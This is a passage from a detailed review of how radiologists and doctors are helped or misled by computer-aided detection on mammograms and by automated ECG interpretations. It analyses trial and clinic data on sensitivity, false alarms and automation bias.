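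The same objection only slightly weakens the evidence for the gain. The 44 readers' unaided sensitivity on the easier cancers was only 0.3 points below the average for all 50, so chance could explain about 0.3 points of their 1.6-point gain.

An earlier analysis, from 2008, was less exposed to this problem. Alberdi and colleagues went back to the trial's paper forms and calculated ability and difficulty from the aided and unaided readings together, so a reader could no longer rank near the top just because of a lucky unaided session. They again found that CAD helped the less able readers. For a reader with an ability of 0.50 and a correctly marked feature that 40% of readers missed, the estimated gain was 10 to 20 points. But the best 10% to 20% of readers did significantly worse with CAD on features of medium difficulty.

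But that analysis covered only cancer features that CAD had marked correctly, so missing prompts can't explain the loss. The researchers suggested that prompts may distract the best readers, or that after seeing many false prompts, these readers learn to be less suspicious of a doubtful feature when it is prompted. The 2013 analysis doesn't clearly tie the loss to missing prompts either. When Povyakalo and colleagues separated the cancers that CAD had marked from those it had missed, they found no significant effect on either group. The six lost about 12 points on the 20 cancers that screening had originally missed, but CAD had marked nine of them.

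The best readers may also have resisted some of the software's errors. AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, reported from Alberdi's presentation of the 2008 results at a Barcelona conference that readers who were better at telling cancers from normal cases were less likely to change their responses because of incorrect marks. These readers could still have done worse on difficult cancers, because dismissing a false mark is a different skill from trusting one's own suspicion when there is no mark. But the finding is evidence against the general view that expert readers are the most easily led by the software.

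The evidence that CAD slightly helped ordinary readers on fairly easy cancers is therefore better than the evidence that it hindered the best readers. A fairer test of the loss would measure ability on one set of cases and CAD's effect on another. The trial's 180 cases came in three sets of 60, so two sets could have been used to rank the readers and the third to compare their aided and unaided results. Even if the loss is real, it comes from reliance on the prompts, because each reader did both readings at the same stage of experience. Later writers have nonetheless cited it as evidence of deskilling.

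### Shared blind spots

In Povyakalo and colleagues' paper, CAD correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers (82%) but only 4 of the 15 difficult ones (27%), a difference that doesn't depend on the six readers. These counts add up to 41, but the paper elsewhere gives a total of 45 marked cancers and doesn't explain the discrepancy. Even if the four extra marks all belonged to difficult cancers, CAD would have marked only 8 of the 15.

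Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, had explained why this matters before the trial's results were published. They borrowed the idea from engineering, where two programs that check each other's work give little protection if they fail on the same inputs. For a reader and CAD examining the same cancers:

Chance that both miss = (chance that CAD misses × chance that the reader misses) + covariance

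The covariance is zero if CAD and the unaided reader miss cancers independently, and positive if the cancers that are hard for one are also hard for the other. In the trial, CAD missed 25% of the cancers and unaided readers missed 24.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the cancer in about 6.2% of readings. According to figures that Alberdi and colleagues published in 2005, both missed it in 14.3%, so the covariance is about 8 percentage points.

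This limits what even a perfect user of CAD could achieve. If readers recalled every cancer that CAD marked and every cancer they would have found alone, their sensitivity would rise by 10.5 points. If CAD's errors had been independent of the readers' errors, CAD could have added 18.6 points while marking the same number of cancers.

Overlap accounts for the missing eight points, but not for why the actual gain was half a point instead of ten. Most of that shortfall arose because readers did not act on all the correct marks. Even with CAD, they failed to recall 12.4% of the cancers it marked, only slightly fewer than they missed without it.

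Strigini and colleagues also used an invented example to show where better software would help most. In it, 90% of cancers are easier to detect and 10% are difficult, and CAD misses 7% of the easier ones and 41% of the difficult ones. CAD's errors make little difference for the easier cancers, which readers miss 14% of the time when CAD marks them and 18% when it doesn't. They matter much more for the difficult cancers, which readers miss 40% of the time when CAD marks them and 90% when it doesn't. Overall, readers miss 189 of every 1,000 cancers.

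If CAD missed a tenth as many of the easier cancers, it would mark about 57 more cancers per 1,000, but readers would find only two more. With the same improvement on difficult cancers, it would mark 37 more, and readers would find 18 more. A designer who judged the software by the share of cancers it marked would choose the first improvement, although the second would help patients far more.

In 2005 Alberdi and colleagues therefore proposed tuning CAD toward the kinds of cancer that readers tend to miss, perhaps separately for each reader. The proposal's weak point is its assumption that new marks on difficult cancers would work as well as existing marks do. Strigini and colleagues warned that cancers grouped as "difficult" may vary in difficulty. Readers and CAD might both find the less difficult ones and miss the rest, without the marks influencing the readers, in which case marking the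 rest would achieve little.

Taylor and colleagues came close to testing this idea in a second experiment, in which 35 of the readers examined 120 cases. These included 44 cancers, each of which one film reader had missed in practice, and the researchers deliberately favored cancers that CAD had marked. Sensitivity rose from 78% without CAD to 81% with it, a better result than in the main trial but just short of statistical significance (95% interval for the change, −0.3 to 6.4 percentage points). Unaided readers recalled these cancers slightly more often than those in the main trial, which suggests that the set contained relatively few of the difficult cancers on which a well-aimed prompt might have made a larger difference.

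## Radiologists' accuracy after CAD entered routine screening

In most reader experiments, radiologists judge old mammograms, and their readings do not affect anyone's care. Clinic records show what happened to patients once CAD was in daily use. But clinics did not adopt CAD at random, so researchers using these records have to separate its effect from other differences between the clinics, the radiologists and the women they screened.

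### Clinics that adopted CAD early

In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of 429,345 screening mammograms from 1998 to 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington State. Seven of the facilities began using the ImageChecker during those years, so the researchers could compare those facilities' results before and after.

| Measure at the seven facilities | Before CAD | After CAD | Statistically significant? |
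|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | Yes |
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | No |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | Yes |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | No |

After the facilities adopted CAD, biopsies rose by 19.7%. For every 1,000 women screened, the facilities recalled about 31 more women and performed about three more biopsies. They found only one more cancer per 20,000 women screened.

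The evidence that CAD increased false alarms is much stronger than the evidence about its effect on sensitivity. Only 156 women screened with CAD developed cancer within a year, too few to distinguish a gain in sensitivity of several percentage points from no gain. CAD's supporters also complained that radiologists had used it for only 7% of the mammograms, and that different radiologists had read the mammograms with and without it (Yee, *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*).

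In 2011, Fenton's team published another study, covering 1.6 million film mammograms from seven states, as Yee reported in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* (2011). Of the 90 facilities, 25 had adopted CAD between 1998 and 2006, and they had used it for an average of 28 months, according to MDedge's *CAD Software Does Not Improve Mammogram Accuracy*. The share of healthy women recalled rose from 8.1% to 8.6%, according to Neff (2011), in *CAD Ineffective, Counterproductive For Breast Cancer Patients*, a much smaller rise than in the first study. Sensitivity for invasive cancer was similar with and without CAD, and the invasive cancers that radiologists found with it were no smaller and no less advanced.

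### What a before-and-after comparison can hide

At a conference in Berlin, Robert Nishikawa, a CAD researcher at the University of Chicago, argued that comparing the number of cancers found each year before and after CAD's introduction could not show its benefit (AuntMinnie, 2011). Suppose that 100 new cancers appear each year, and that radiologists find 80 of them that year and the other 20 at the next year's screening. They find 100 cancers a year, 80 new and 20 missed the year before. If CAD halves the number they miss, they find 110 in its first year, 90 new and 20 missed earlier. From the second year on, they find 90 new and 10 missed earlier, so the total returns to 100 even though ten women a year learn of their cancer a year sooner.

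An unchanged detection rate is therefore weak evidence against CAD. Nishikawa recommended looking at the size and stage of the cancers instead, but the 2011 study found no improvement in either for invasive cancers.

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, raised a related objection to the sensitivity figures, which can understate the gain from CAD. A hypothetical clinic finds 800 cancers a year, and another 200 women learn they have cancer within a year of a negative mammogram. Its measured sensitivity is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. CAD then finds 100 more cancers that would otherwise have waited until the next screening, and sensitivity becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. Those 100 cancers were also present before CAD, but nobody counted them as missed. Counting them would have put the earlier sensitivity at 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%, so the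 true gain is about nine points, while the measured gain is less than two.

The objection is sound, but this flaw can only shrink a benefit, not turn it into a loss, because finding extra cancers still raises measured sensitivity a little. Levman suggested that the flaw might explain why the 2011 study found lower sensitivity at facilities with CAD than at those that never used it, but in the worked example the clinic with CAD still scores higher. Differences between the facilities are a more likely explanation.

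Levman also argued that CAD had moved detection toward earlier disease. At the seven facilities in the 2007 study, radiologists found 34% more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), which is cancer still confined to a milk duct, and 12% fewer invasive cancers. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. Fenton's team then examined the records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89 on Medicare. AuntMinnie's *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study* reported that the odds of a DCIS diagnosis were 17% higher at sites with CAD, but the incidence of invasive cancer did not differ. The ASCO Post reported that diagnoses of early-stage invasive cancer were 6% higher, and that extra imaging of women without cancer was 19% higher.

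CAD probably helps radiologists find more DCIS. It is good at marking calcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that often reveal DCIS. It is less clear whether patients benefit, because DCIS usually grows slowly and finding more of it helps only if treatment prevents invasive cancers that would have caused harm.

### The same radiologists with and without CAD

The study by Lehman and colleagues was more recent and covered only digital mammograms. In it, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read 625,625 screening examinations from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without it.

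| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 examinations | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers missed per 1,000 examinations | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the same 107 radiologists | 90.7% | 89.6% |

None of the differences among all radiologists was significant. Nishikawa's argument explains why the number of cancers found might stay at 4.1 even if CAD were useful. It explains less well the results for missed cancers, those found within a year of a negative mammogram and before the next screening. If CAD were catching cancers early, there should have been fewer of these, but the rate was slightly higher with CAD.

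Of the women screened with CAD, 73% had last had a mammogram about a year earlier, compared with 58% of those screened without it. This matters because frequent screening leaves fewer large, obvious cancers to find. In Fenton's 2007 data, radiologists caught 77% of cancers in women who had waited 9 to 15 months since their last mammogram and 88% in those who had waited 21 to 27 months. Lehman and colleagues adjusted for this difference, as well as for age, race or ethnicity, year and region, and still found no benefit from CAD.

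The researchers could not adjust for the radiologists' skill. Of the 271 radiologists, 82 always used CAD and 82 never did. If the clinics without CAD employed better readers, the software would look worse than it was. The other 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without, often because they worked at more than one site. For each of them, the researchers compared the readings made with CAD to those made without it. Any lasting trait of a radiologist, such as training or general caution, affects both sets of readings, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

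This stronger comparison gave the worse result for CAD. Sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without it, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. These figures correspond to odds of catching a cancer of about 5 to 1 with CAD and 8.6 to 1 without it. After adjustment, the odds with CAD were roughly half those without it (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). Starting from a sensitivity of 89.6%, that interval corresponds to a loss of between 0.3 and 18 points. This is a reliance effect, and it does not show whether the radiologists' unaided skill had changed.

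There is good reason to doubt the size of the loss, because it rests on a difference of roughly 14 cancers. The 107 radiologists read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD. At the cancer rate among all the study's examinations read without CAD, these would have included about 226 cancers, or two per radiologist. Missing 10.4% of them means about 24 missed cancers, compared with about 38 at the radiologists' miss rate with CAD.

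Most of these radiologists also rarely read without CAD, and half used it for at least 93% of their examinations. Their few unaided readings may have come from a second clinic with different patients, equipment or working habits, and comparing each radiologist's aided and unaided readings does not remove differences between clinics. The analysis did not adjust for the year of the examination either. If the unaided readings came mostly from the early years, before a clinic bought CAD, the effect of anything else that changed later would look like an effect of the software.

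Lehman and colleagues urged caution because the result came from a subgroup analysis. Researchers who examine several subsets of their data will sometimes find a significant difference by chance, and this difference was only just significant, with an upper confidence limit of 0.97.

The 6.3-point loss of sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with the laboratory results. Experiments had shown that readers using CAD catch fewer of the cancers it leaves unmarked, but those cancers are a minority. If CAD marked 90% of cancers and did not change how often readers caught those, sensitivity to the other 10% would have to fall by 63 points to produce the overall loss. Even if CAD marked only 76%, the lowest rate reported from an American clinic, sensitivity to unmarked cancers would have to fall by 26 points. In Taplin's experiment it fell by about seven. CAD could plausibly have caused some loss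 of sensitivity, but probably less than 6.3 points.

### Why a reading made just before the prompts can mislead

Sequential studies, which compare a radiologist's decisions just before and just after the prompts appear, produced results much more favorable to CAD. The best known, by Freer and Ulissey in 2001, covered 12,860 women at a community breast center. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, CAD increased the number of cancers found by 19.5% and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. The radiologists found 41 cancers by themselves and eight more after seeing the prompts, with about 150 more women recalled.

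AuntMinnie reported that Nishikawa pooled seven sequential studies and calculated that CAD had increased cancers found by 9.3% and recalls by 12.4%. Elsewhere, the same report gave the increase in cancers found as 5.3%. Both figures are higher than the average increase in the before-and-after studies, which was less than 2%.

Part of the contrast comes from the problem Nishikawa identified in the before-and-after studies. But the sequential design is also biased, because radiologists who follow the rules for using CAD can only add recalls in their second decision, after seeing the prompts. The study can therefore count cancers that the prompts helped radiologists find, but not cancers that the prompts caused them to miss.

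The first reading is also a poor measure of how well a radiologist reads without CAD. A hypothetical radiologist might find 80 of 100 cancers when working alone, but only 74 on the first reading when she knows prompts will follow, because she looks less carefully. The prompts then reveal six more. In a sequential study, CAD would appear to increase detection by 8%, from 74 to 80, even though she found 80 without it. Recording the two decisions more carefully wouldn't reveal the problem, because her first reading was already worse.

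Nishikawa, who favored sequential studies, acknowledged that a busy radiologist might glance at the mammogram, look at the prompts and only then do the real reading. Bias could also run in the other direction. Radiologists who know that colleagues will see the results may search unusually hard at first, to avoid embarrassment if the software finds something they missed, and that would leave less for CAD to add. Nishikawa said the published studies did not show which of these biases, if either, had occurred.

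Some laboratory evidence suggests that the bias can be small. *What's the Control in Studies Measuring the Effect of Computer-Aided Detection* compared two ways of measuring unaided accuracy. In one experiment, 19 readers examined CT scans of the colon from 100 patients. They detected 46.6% of the patients with polyps when they read without CAD in a separate session, 48.7% when they read just before seeing the prompts, and 52.1% with the prompts. Expecting prompts did not make them less accurate, and using that reading as the baseline slightly understated the gain from CAD. Three radiologists reading chest X-rays showed even smaller differences. But these readers knew they were taking a test, and a radiologist with a long list of patients has more reason to save time on a reading that isn't final.

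One way to discourage radiologists from skimming a mammogram before they see the prompts is to withhold the prompts from a small share of cases, as Gilbert's team did in one study. The readers knew they would sometimes get no prompts, so any first reading might be the only one. Nishikawa thought this probably removed the incentive to skim, though it might also make readers more careful than usual.

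### CAD as a substitute for a second radiologist

CADET II, a British trial by Gilbert and colleagues, avoided sequential readings by testing whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. The researchers randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centers to have their mammograms read by one method, the other or, in most cases, both (*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, 2008).

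Among the 28,204 women in that group whose results the researchers could evaluate, the two methods together found 227 cancers. Double reading found 199 and single reading with CAD found 198. These totals imply that both methods found 170 of the cancers, only double reading found 29, and only single reading with CAD found 28. Single reading with CAD led to the recall of 3.9% of the women, compared with 3.4% for double reading, a difference of about 140 recalls.

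This trial is the best evidence that CAD can be useful in practice. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a second reader usually finds 4% to 13% more cancers. If the second readers in the trial added that much, the single readers with CAD must have done better than an ordinary single reader. But the trial had no group with one reader and no CAD, so it did not measure the gain directly. Its sensitivity of 87.2% also isn't comparable with the American figures, because it leaves out cancers that both methods missed.

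The trial is compatible with the American results. It suggests that one reader with CAD could replace two readers, which was the choice British screening centers faced. Most American clinics already used a single reader, so their choice was whether to add CAD.

Matthew Gromet, a radiologist in Charlotte, North Carolina, compared CAD with single reading. Imaging Technology News (2008) reported that single readers with CAD had higher sensitivity than the first reader in a double-reading program, with only a small rise in recalls. Levman puts the advantage at nine percentage points. The first reader knows that a colleague will look at the same mammogram, which may encourage a less careful reading, as waiting for prompts does. CAD may therefore account for only part of the nine points.

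Test-set experiments from the same period also produced conflicting results. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, 19 radiologists examined 120 cases, including 31 cancers found after a negative screening. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%. Much of the gain in sensitivity probably came from recalling more women in general.

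Cole and colleagues found no effect from CAD in a 2014 experiment with images from a large American trial of digital mammography. Yee reported in *CAD with digital mammo doesn't improve radiologist performance* (2014) that CAD made no significant difference to radiologists' performance and did not change their diagnostic decisions. Few radiologists became more sensitive with CAD, although they had room to improve. If radiologists largely ignore the prompts, CAD can do little to help or harm their reading.

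### What CAD's defenders replied

Defenders of CAD often objected that the clinic studies had tested old software. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, told Yee in 2011 that Fenton's data ended in 2006 and that CAD had improved greatly since then. The manufacturer Hologic had made a similar objection to the 2007 study, according to Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*. The results for digital mammograms through 2009 partly answer this objection because they don't depend on film. But that study averaged over all the CAD systems in use, so it can't rule out that some products were better than others.

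Another reply was that radiologists need time to learn how to use CAD. Fenton's team had tested this in 2007 by leaving out each facility's first three months with CAD, which made little difference. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and found no differences on any measure, although they did not publish the figures. This is good evidence against the claim that inexperience was hiding a benefit. It is weaker evidence on whether inexperience explains the loss among the 107 radiologists, because the separate analysis of that group included the first year.

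The hardest reply to test is that radiologists were misusing CAD. Bonnie Rush, a breast-imaging consultant, told Yee that some radiologists looked at the marks before the images and used the marks to justify a finding, which could lead to needless biopsies. Neff reported that Fenton's team also thought radiologists in ordinary practice might follow the instructions less strictly than those in trials. The clinic studies did not record whether radiologists looked at the images or the marks first. If misuse was common, CAD may work better when used correctly than these studies found, but the results still describe the care patients received.

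Nishikawa suspected that radiologists also misused CAD by ignoring correct prompts. In Yeager's *In CAD We Trust?*, he suggested that clinics review every cancer they had missed, and he expected them to find some that CAD had marked. Wendie Berg, a radiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, had the opposite concern, telling Yee that radiologists might have become complacent about subtle masses, which CAD marks less reliably than calcifications.

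Nishikawa's proposed review could help distinguish between these explanations. If CAD had marked most of the missed cancers, the main problem would be that radiologists dismissed correct prompts. If many of the missed cancers were visible but unmarked, Berg's worry would be more plausible, but a clinic would still need unaided readings of the same mammograms to know whether its radiologists would have caught those cancers without CAD.

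## How wrong computer statements change ECG readings and treatment

ECG programs print a diagnosis, so researchers can count how often readers give the same wrong answer as the software, as well as how often they miss the right one. Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) did this in *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, a randomized trial with 30 internal medicine residents (qualified doctors training in a specialty).

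The residents read 23 ECGs in two sets of similar difficulty. One group saw computer statements only with the second set, and the other group saw them only with the first. No resident read the same ECG twice. Two cardiologists also read the ECGs and judged whether the software was right. The researchers scored individual findings, and one ECG could contain several, such as an abnormal rhythm and an old heart attack.

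| Measure | Without the statement | With the statement |
|---|---|---|
| All findings: read correctly | 48.9% | 55.4% |
| Findings where the statement was right: read correctly | 53.1% | 68.1% |
| Findings where the statement was wrong: read correctly | 56.7% | 48.3% |
| Agreement with the wrong statement | 34.6% | 67.7% |

On average, the computer statements helped. Accuracy rose by 15 percentage points when they were right and fell by 8.4 points when they were wrong. The fall could have been due to chance (p = 0.131), but the rise in agreement with wrong statements was statistically significant.

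The last two rows look inconsistent. Residents shown a wrong statement read 48.3% of the findings correctly and agreed with the error 67.7% of the time. These percentages add up to 116%, so they can't be shares of the same answers. Perhaps some residents wrote down a true finding and also copied a false one from the printout. If they got credit for the true finding and lost none for the false one, the 8.4-point fall in accuracy understates the harm.

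Residents who had not seen the software's wrong statement still made the same mistake in 34.6% of cases. An ECG that is hard for the program is often hard for a doctor too, just as mammogram readers and CAD tend to miss the same cancers. The influence of the wrong statements is therefore the 33-point rise in agreement, not the full 67.7%.

### The findings missing from the comparison

The net-effect formula can't be applied directly to Tsai's figures, because the findings where the computer's statement was right and those where it was wrong don't add up to the total. Without the computer, residents read 53.1% of one group and 56.7% of the other correctly. Their overall score of 48.9% was lower than both, so the total must include other findings on which they did worse.

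These were probably findings the cardiologists reported and the software didn't mention. If they made up a fifth of the total, the residents would have read only 18% to 32% of them correctly on their own. The software then wouldn't have helped with the findings that were hardest for residents, just as CAD failed to mark most of the difficult cancers in the British trial.

Using only the two known groups, the formula would imply that the software was right about 64% of the findings, because that mix produces the overall gain of 6.5 points. This estimate is unreliable, since it ignores whatever happened to the remaining findings. The two groups can answer a narrower question, which is how often a printed statement has to be right to do more good than harm. If p is the share of statements that are right, the gains and losses balance when:

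p × 15.0 = (1 − p) × 8.4

The computer statements would break even if about 36% of them were correct (8.4 ÷ 23.4). If wrong statements did twice as much damage, that share would rise to only about 53%. On the figures from Taplin's study, CAD would have had to mark 95% of cancers to break even. The computer statements could be wrong more often because they helped much more when they were right. They gave many residents answers they didn't have, while CAD mostly marked cancers that radiologists would have found anyway.

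The margin is narrower for abnormal ECGs. Shah and Rubin found that computer readings of a rhythm other than sinus rhythm were right only 59.3% of the time. Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (*The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, 2025) judged the software wrong on about 39% of ECGs from 526 Polish adults with cardiovascular complaints. The error rate was 46% for people aged 60 or over and 32% for younger adults. The break-even calculation also treats all findings as equally important, although missing a heart attack can do far more harm than mislabeling a few extra beats.

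Tsai's residents also lost accuracy by not using correct computer statements. When the computer was right, they still failed to give the correct finding 31.9% of the time, though some may have left out findings that seemed trivial. Accepting every correct statement would have gained them far more than the 8.4 points they lost to wrong ones, so simply telling doctors to distrust the printout could make their readings worse.

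### Readers with more and less training

Doctors differ widely in how well they read ECGs. NEJM Journal Watch summarized a systematic review of 78 studies, in which average accuracy was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practicing physicians and 75% for cardiologists and doctors training in cardiology. Less skilled readers have more to gain from a correct computer statement, but they are also less likely to notice when the computer is wrong.

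Hillson, Connelly and Liu (1995), in *The Effects of Computer-assisted Electrocardiographic Interpretation on Physicians' Diagnostic Decisions*, gave 40 family physicians and general internists around Minneapolis ten written cases with ECGs. Half of the physicians also received the computer reports. The physicians with reports agreed more often than the others with the diagnoses in the original cases, especially in two cases where the report named an uncommon condition. They also spent 15 seconds (25%) less on each ECG.

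But when a report was wrong, the physicians who had it were also more likely to agree with it. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) describes two ECGs on which the software had named the wrong rhythm. In a group of about 20 physicians, 24% (roughly five people) corrected one error and 10% (roughly two) corrected the other. Physicians without the reports could also have misread those rhythms, so the software may not have caused all of the remaining errors.

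Cardiologists benefited from the software too. In *The impact of Computer-assisted Test Interpretation on Physician Decision Making* (Brailer, Kroch and Pauly, 1997), 22 cardiologists each read 40 matched pairs of ECGs, with a computer interpretation for only one ECG in each pair. With the software, they took 28% less time and agreed more closely with an expert standard, without reporting more false findings. The benefit was greatest for ECGs with many clear-cut diagnoses.

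The steady rate of false findings is good evidence that faster reading did not make the cardiologists accept more of the software's false alarms overall. It is weaker evidence about omissions, or about how the cardiologists responded when a statement was wrong. The two ECGs in each pair were similar but not identical, so the comparison also depends on how well the researchers matched them.

In a much larger experiment, *Impact of Computer-Interpreted ECGs on the Accuracy of Healthcare Professionals* (Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2023), 892 health professionals with a wider range of skill read 30 ECGs, first without the computer's interpretation and then with it. GE HealthCare's *When—and where—can ECG algorithms help humans?* reported accuracy gains of 10% for cardiology fellows, 16.1% for nurses and 19.9% for medical students. GE makes ECG machines and had an interest in the result,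 but the order fits the idea that the least skilled had the most to learn from the software. Some of the gain may have come from looking at the same ECG a second time. The averages also combine cases where the computer's statement was right with cases where it was wrong.

In *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, Novotny, Bond and colleagues tested wrong statements more directly. They recruited 15 cardiology fellows and 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine, such as hematology and oncology, at a Czech university hospital. The fellows read 100 ECGs, 23 of which showed life-threatening conditions. In one round they saw no diagnosis, and in another they saw a single diagnosis, which the researchers deliberately made wrong for half of the ECGs. Half of the fellows did these two rounds in the opposite order, and the rounds were four weeks apart. In a third round, the fellows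 saw several diagnoses at once.

When the single diagnosis was right, cardiology fellows accepted it 89.6% of the time and the others 87.5%, and the two groups were about equally accurate. When it was wrong, cardiology fellows accepted it 30.7% of the time and the others 42.3%, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that right statements help less expert readers catch up than that expertise protects against wrong ones.

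In *Automation bias in medicine* (2018), Bond, Novotny and colleagues analyzed what appear to be the same 9,000 readings. They reported that wrong statements reduced accuracy by 43.2% among cardiology fellows and 58.95% among the other readers. The statistical model in the other paper suggests that accuracy fell much less than this relative to unaided readings, so these percentages may not be comparisons with unaided readings.

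In the model, the odds of a correct reading were 1.4 times as high with no statement, and 10.87 times as high with a right statement, as with a wrong one. For a fellow who reads 60% of ECGs correctly with no statement, this corresponds to about 52% with wrong statements and 92% with right ones. The relative drop from 92% to 52% is 44%, close to the reported figure for cardiology fellows, while the relative drop from 60% to 52% is only 14%.

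Bond and colleagues therefore probably compared wrong statements with right ones, which measures how much it matters whether the software is right, not the reliance effect. The conversion is rough because the model combines both groups and adjusts for how confident the readers felt.

The fellows accepted wrong statements less often than Tsai's residents did. One possible reason is that Tsai's wrong statements came from real software, while the Czech researchers made theirs up. Real software errors may be more plausible because they arise from confusing features of the tracing. Seeing a wrong statement on every second ECG may also have made the fellows suspicious of all the statements. If either explanation is right, doctors in a clinic might accept more wrong statements than the fellows did.

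The fellows rated their confidence in each reading from 1 to 10. These ratings were only weakly correlated with accuracy, at about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Among cardiology fellows, the correlation fell from 0.21 without a computer statement to 0.12 with a wrong one. Cardiology fellows were also more confident than the others even when their errors were potentially dangerous. Doctors who checked the software only when they felt unsure would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

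### A changed treatment with an unchanged reading

Most of these experiments scored only how doctors interpreted the ECG. Southern and Arnsten also tested treatment decisions in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009). At teaching conferences, they presented a short case to 105 residents in internal and emergency medicine and asked them to interpret an ECG and choose a treatment. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts included a computer statement that falsely reported acute ischemia (a sudden shortage of blood to the heart muscle), and the others had no computer statement.

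The false statement did not significantly change how the residents read the ECG (p = 0.62). But 30% of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through narrowed or blocked arteries, compared with 10% of those who did not see it. Among residents who read the ECG as showing ischemia, 54% of those who saw the statement recommended the procedure, compared with 25% of those who did not.

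The statement may have worked as a second opinion. A resident who already suspected ischemia could have become sure enough to recommend an invasive procedure, while writing the same interpretation as before.

That is probably not the whole explanation. In the group without the statement, a quarter of the residents who saw ischemia recommended revascularization. Only 10% of the whole group recommended it, so at most 40% can have seen ischemia. If 40% of the group with the statement also saw ischemia, those residents would account for about 22 of the 30 percentage points. The other eight would have to come from residents who recommended the procedure without seeing ischemia on the ECG. They may have trusted the software over their own reading.

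The numbers behind this calculation are small. If the two groups were equal in size, about 16 residents recommended revascularization in one and five in the other. Southern and Arnsten also used only one ECG, and choosing a treatment on a handout is very different from sending a patient for a procedure. But if they had scored only the readings, they would have concluded that the false statement had no effect. Other experiments that measured only readings may have missed similar effects on treatment.

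### False diagnoses of atrial fibrillation in clinics

In Sweden, Lindow and colleagues studied how software errors affected the treatment of real patients. They looked for ECGs that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related disorder in which the upper chambers of the heart beat very fast but regularly. Patients with either condition may need anticoagulants, drugs that lower the risk of stroke by preventing blood clots but can cause serious bleeding. A false diagnosis can therefore expose a patient to the risk of bleeding for no benefit.

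The researchers searched 15,799 ECGs recorded at 31 health centers in the Kronoberg region in the first half of 2016. The software had reported atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter for 988 patients. Experts reread one ECG from each and found that the software was wrong for 89 of them (9%). It was wrong in 62 of 908 reports of fibrillation (7%) and 27 of 80 reports of flutter (34%). In about half of the 89, extra heartbeats had made the rhythm irregular. In one, movements of the patient's left leg had produced waves that the software classified as flutter.

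The primary care physician's own interpretation was available for 77 of the 89 patients. The physicians had corrected 41 of the errors and accepted 36. Twelve patients began taking anticoagulants they did not need. Because of the false diagnoses, physicians also referred ten patients to an emergency department and five for a heart ultrasound.

Only 3% of the misdiagnosed patients had come in with palpitations, and about half had come for a routine visit, so the computer often reported a rhythm problem that the patient's symptoms gave no reason to suspect. In nine cases the physician consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. Physicians may have referred the ECGs that already looked doubtful, so cardiologists might not correct every error if all such ECGs were referred.

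The 36 accepted errors don't measure automation bias directly, because some physicians would have made the same mistake unaided. If they had done so as often as Tsai's residents, they would have misread about 27 of the 77 ECGs without the software, which would then account for only nine of the 36 errors. Nine is only an illustration, because the doctors and ECGs were different, and the number for Sweden can't be determined without unaided readings.

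None of the 12 patients had a major bleed on record. This is only slightly reassuring, because Lindow and colleagues put the usual rate at 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients a year, which is at most about half a bleed a year among 12 patients. Five of the patients later received a correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional anticoagulation service. The researchers warned that a diagnosis tends to stay with a patient and may influence later treatment.

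Lindow's team describes an earlier study by Bogun and colleagues (2004) in which hospital doctors corrected more of the software's errors. The software's statements of atrial fibrillation or flutter were wrong 19% of the time, and the doctors who had ordered the ECGs left 24% of those errors uncorrected. Lindow's team says that the misdiagnosis changed treatment in 42% of patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, reports that 10% of patients received unnecessary drugs in what seems to be the same study. The two figures agree if the 42% refers only to patients whose error went uncorrected, since 42% of 24% is 10%.

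| Step | Swedish primary care | Hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of atrial fibrillation or flutter that were wrong | 9% | 19% |
| Wrong statements that doctors did not correct | 47% | 24% |
| Uncorrected errors that led to unneeded drugs | 33% | 42% |
| All such statements that led to unneeded drugs | about 1% | about 2% |

The hospital doctors failed to correct a smaller share of errors, but their software made about twice as many, so more of their patients may have received unneeded drugs. Estimating how many patients come to harm requires both the software's error rate and the doctors' correction rate.

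Serious harm seems to have been rare. The 12 Swedish patients were about one for every 1,300 ECGs recorded. *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* (2003), a review of research published up to 2002, also found that misread ECGs seldom harmed patients. But Katoh and colleagues noted in 2021 that very few studies had examined how often the software's diagnoses were wrong in practice.

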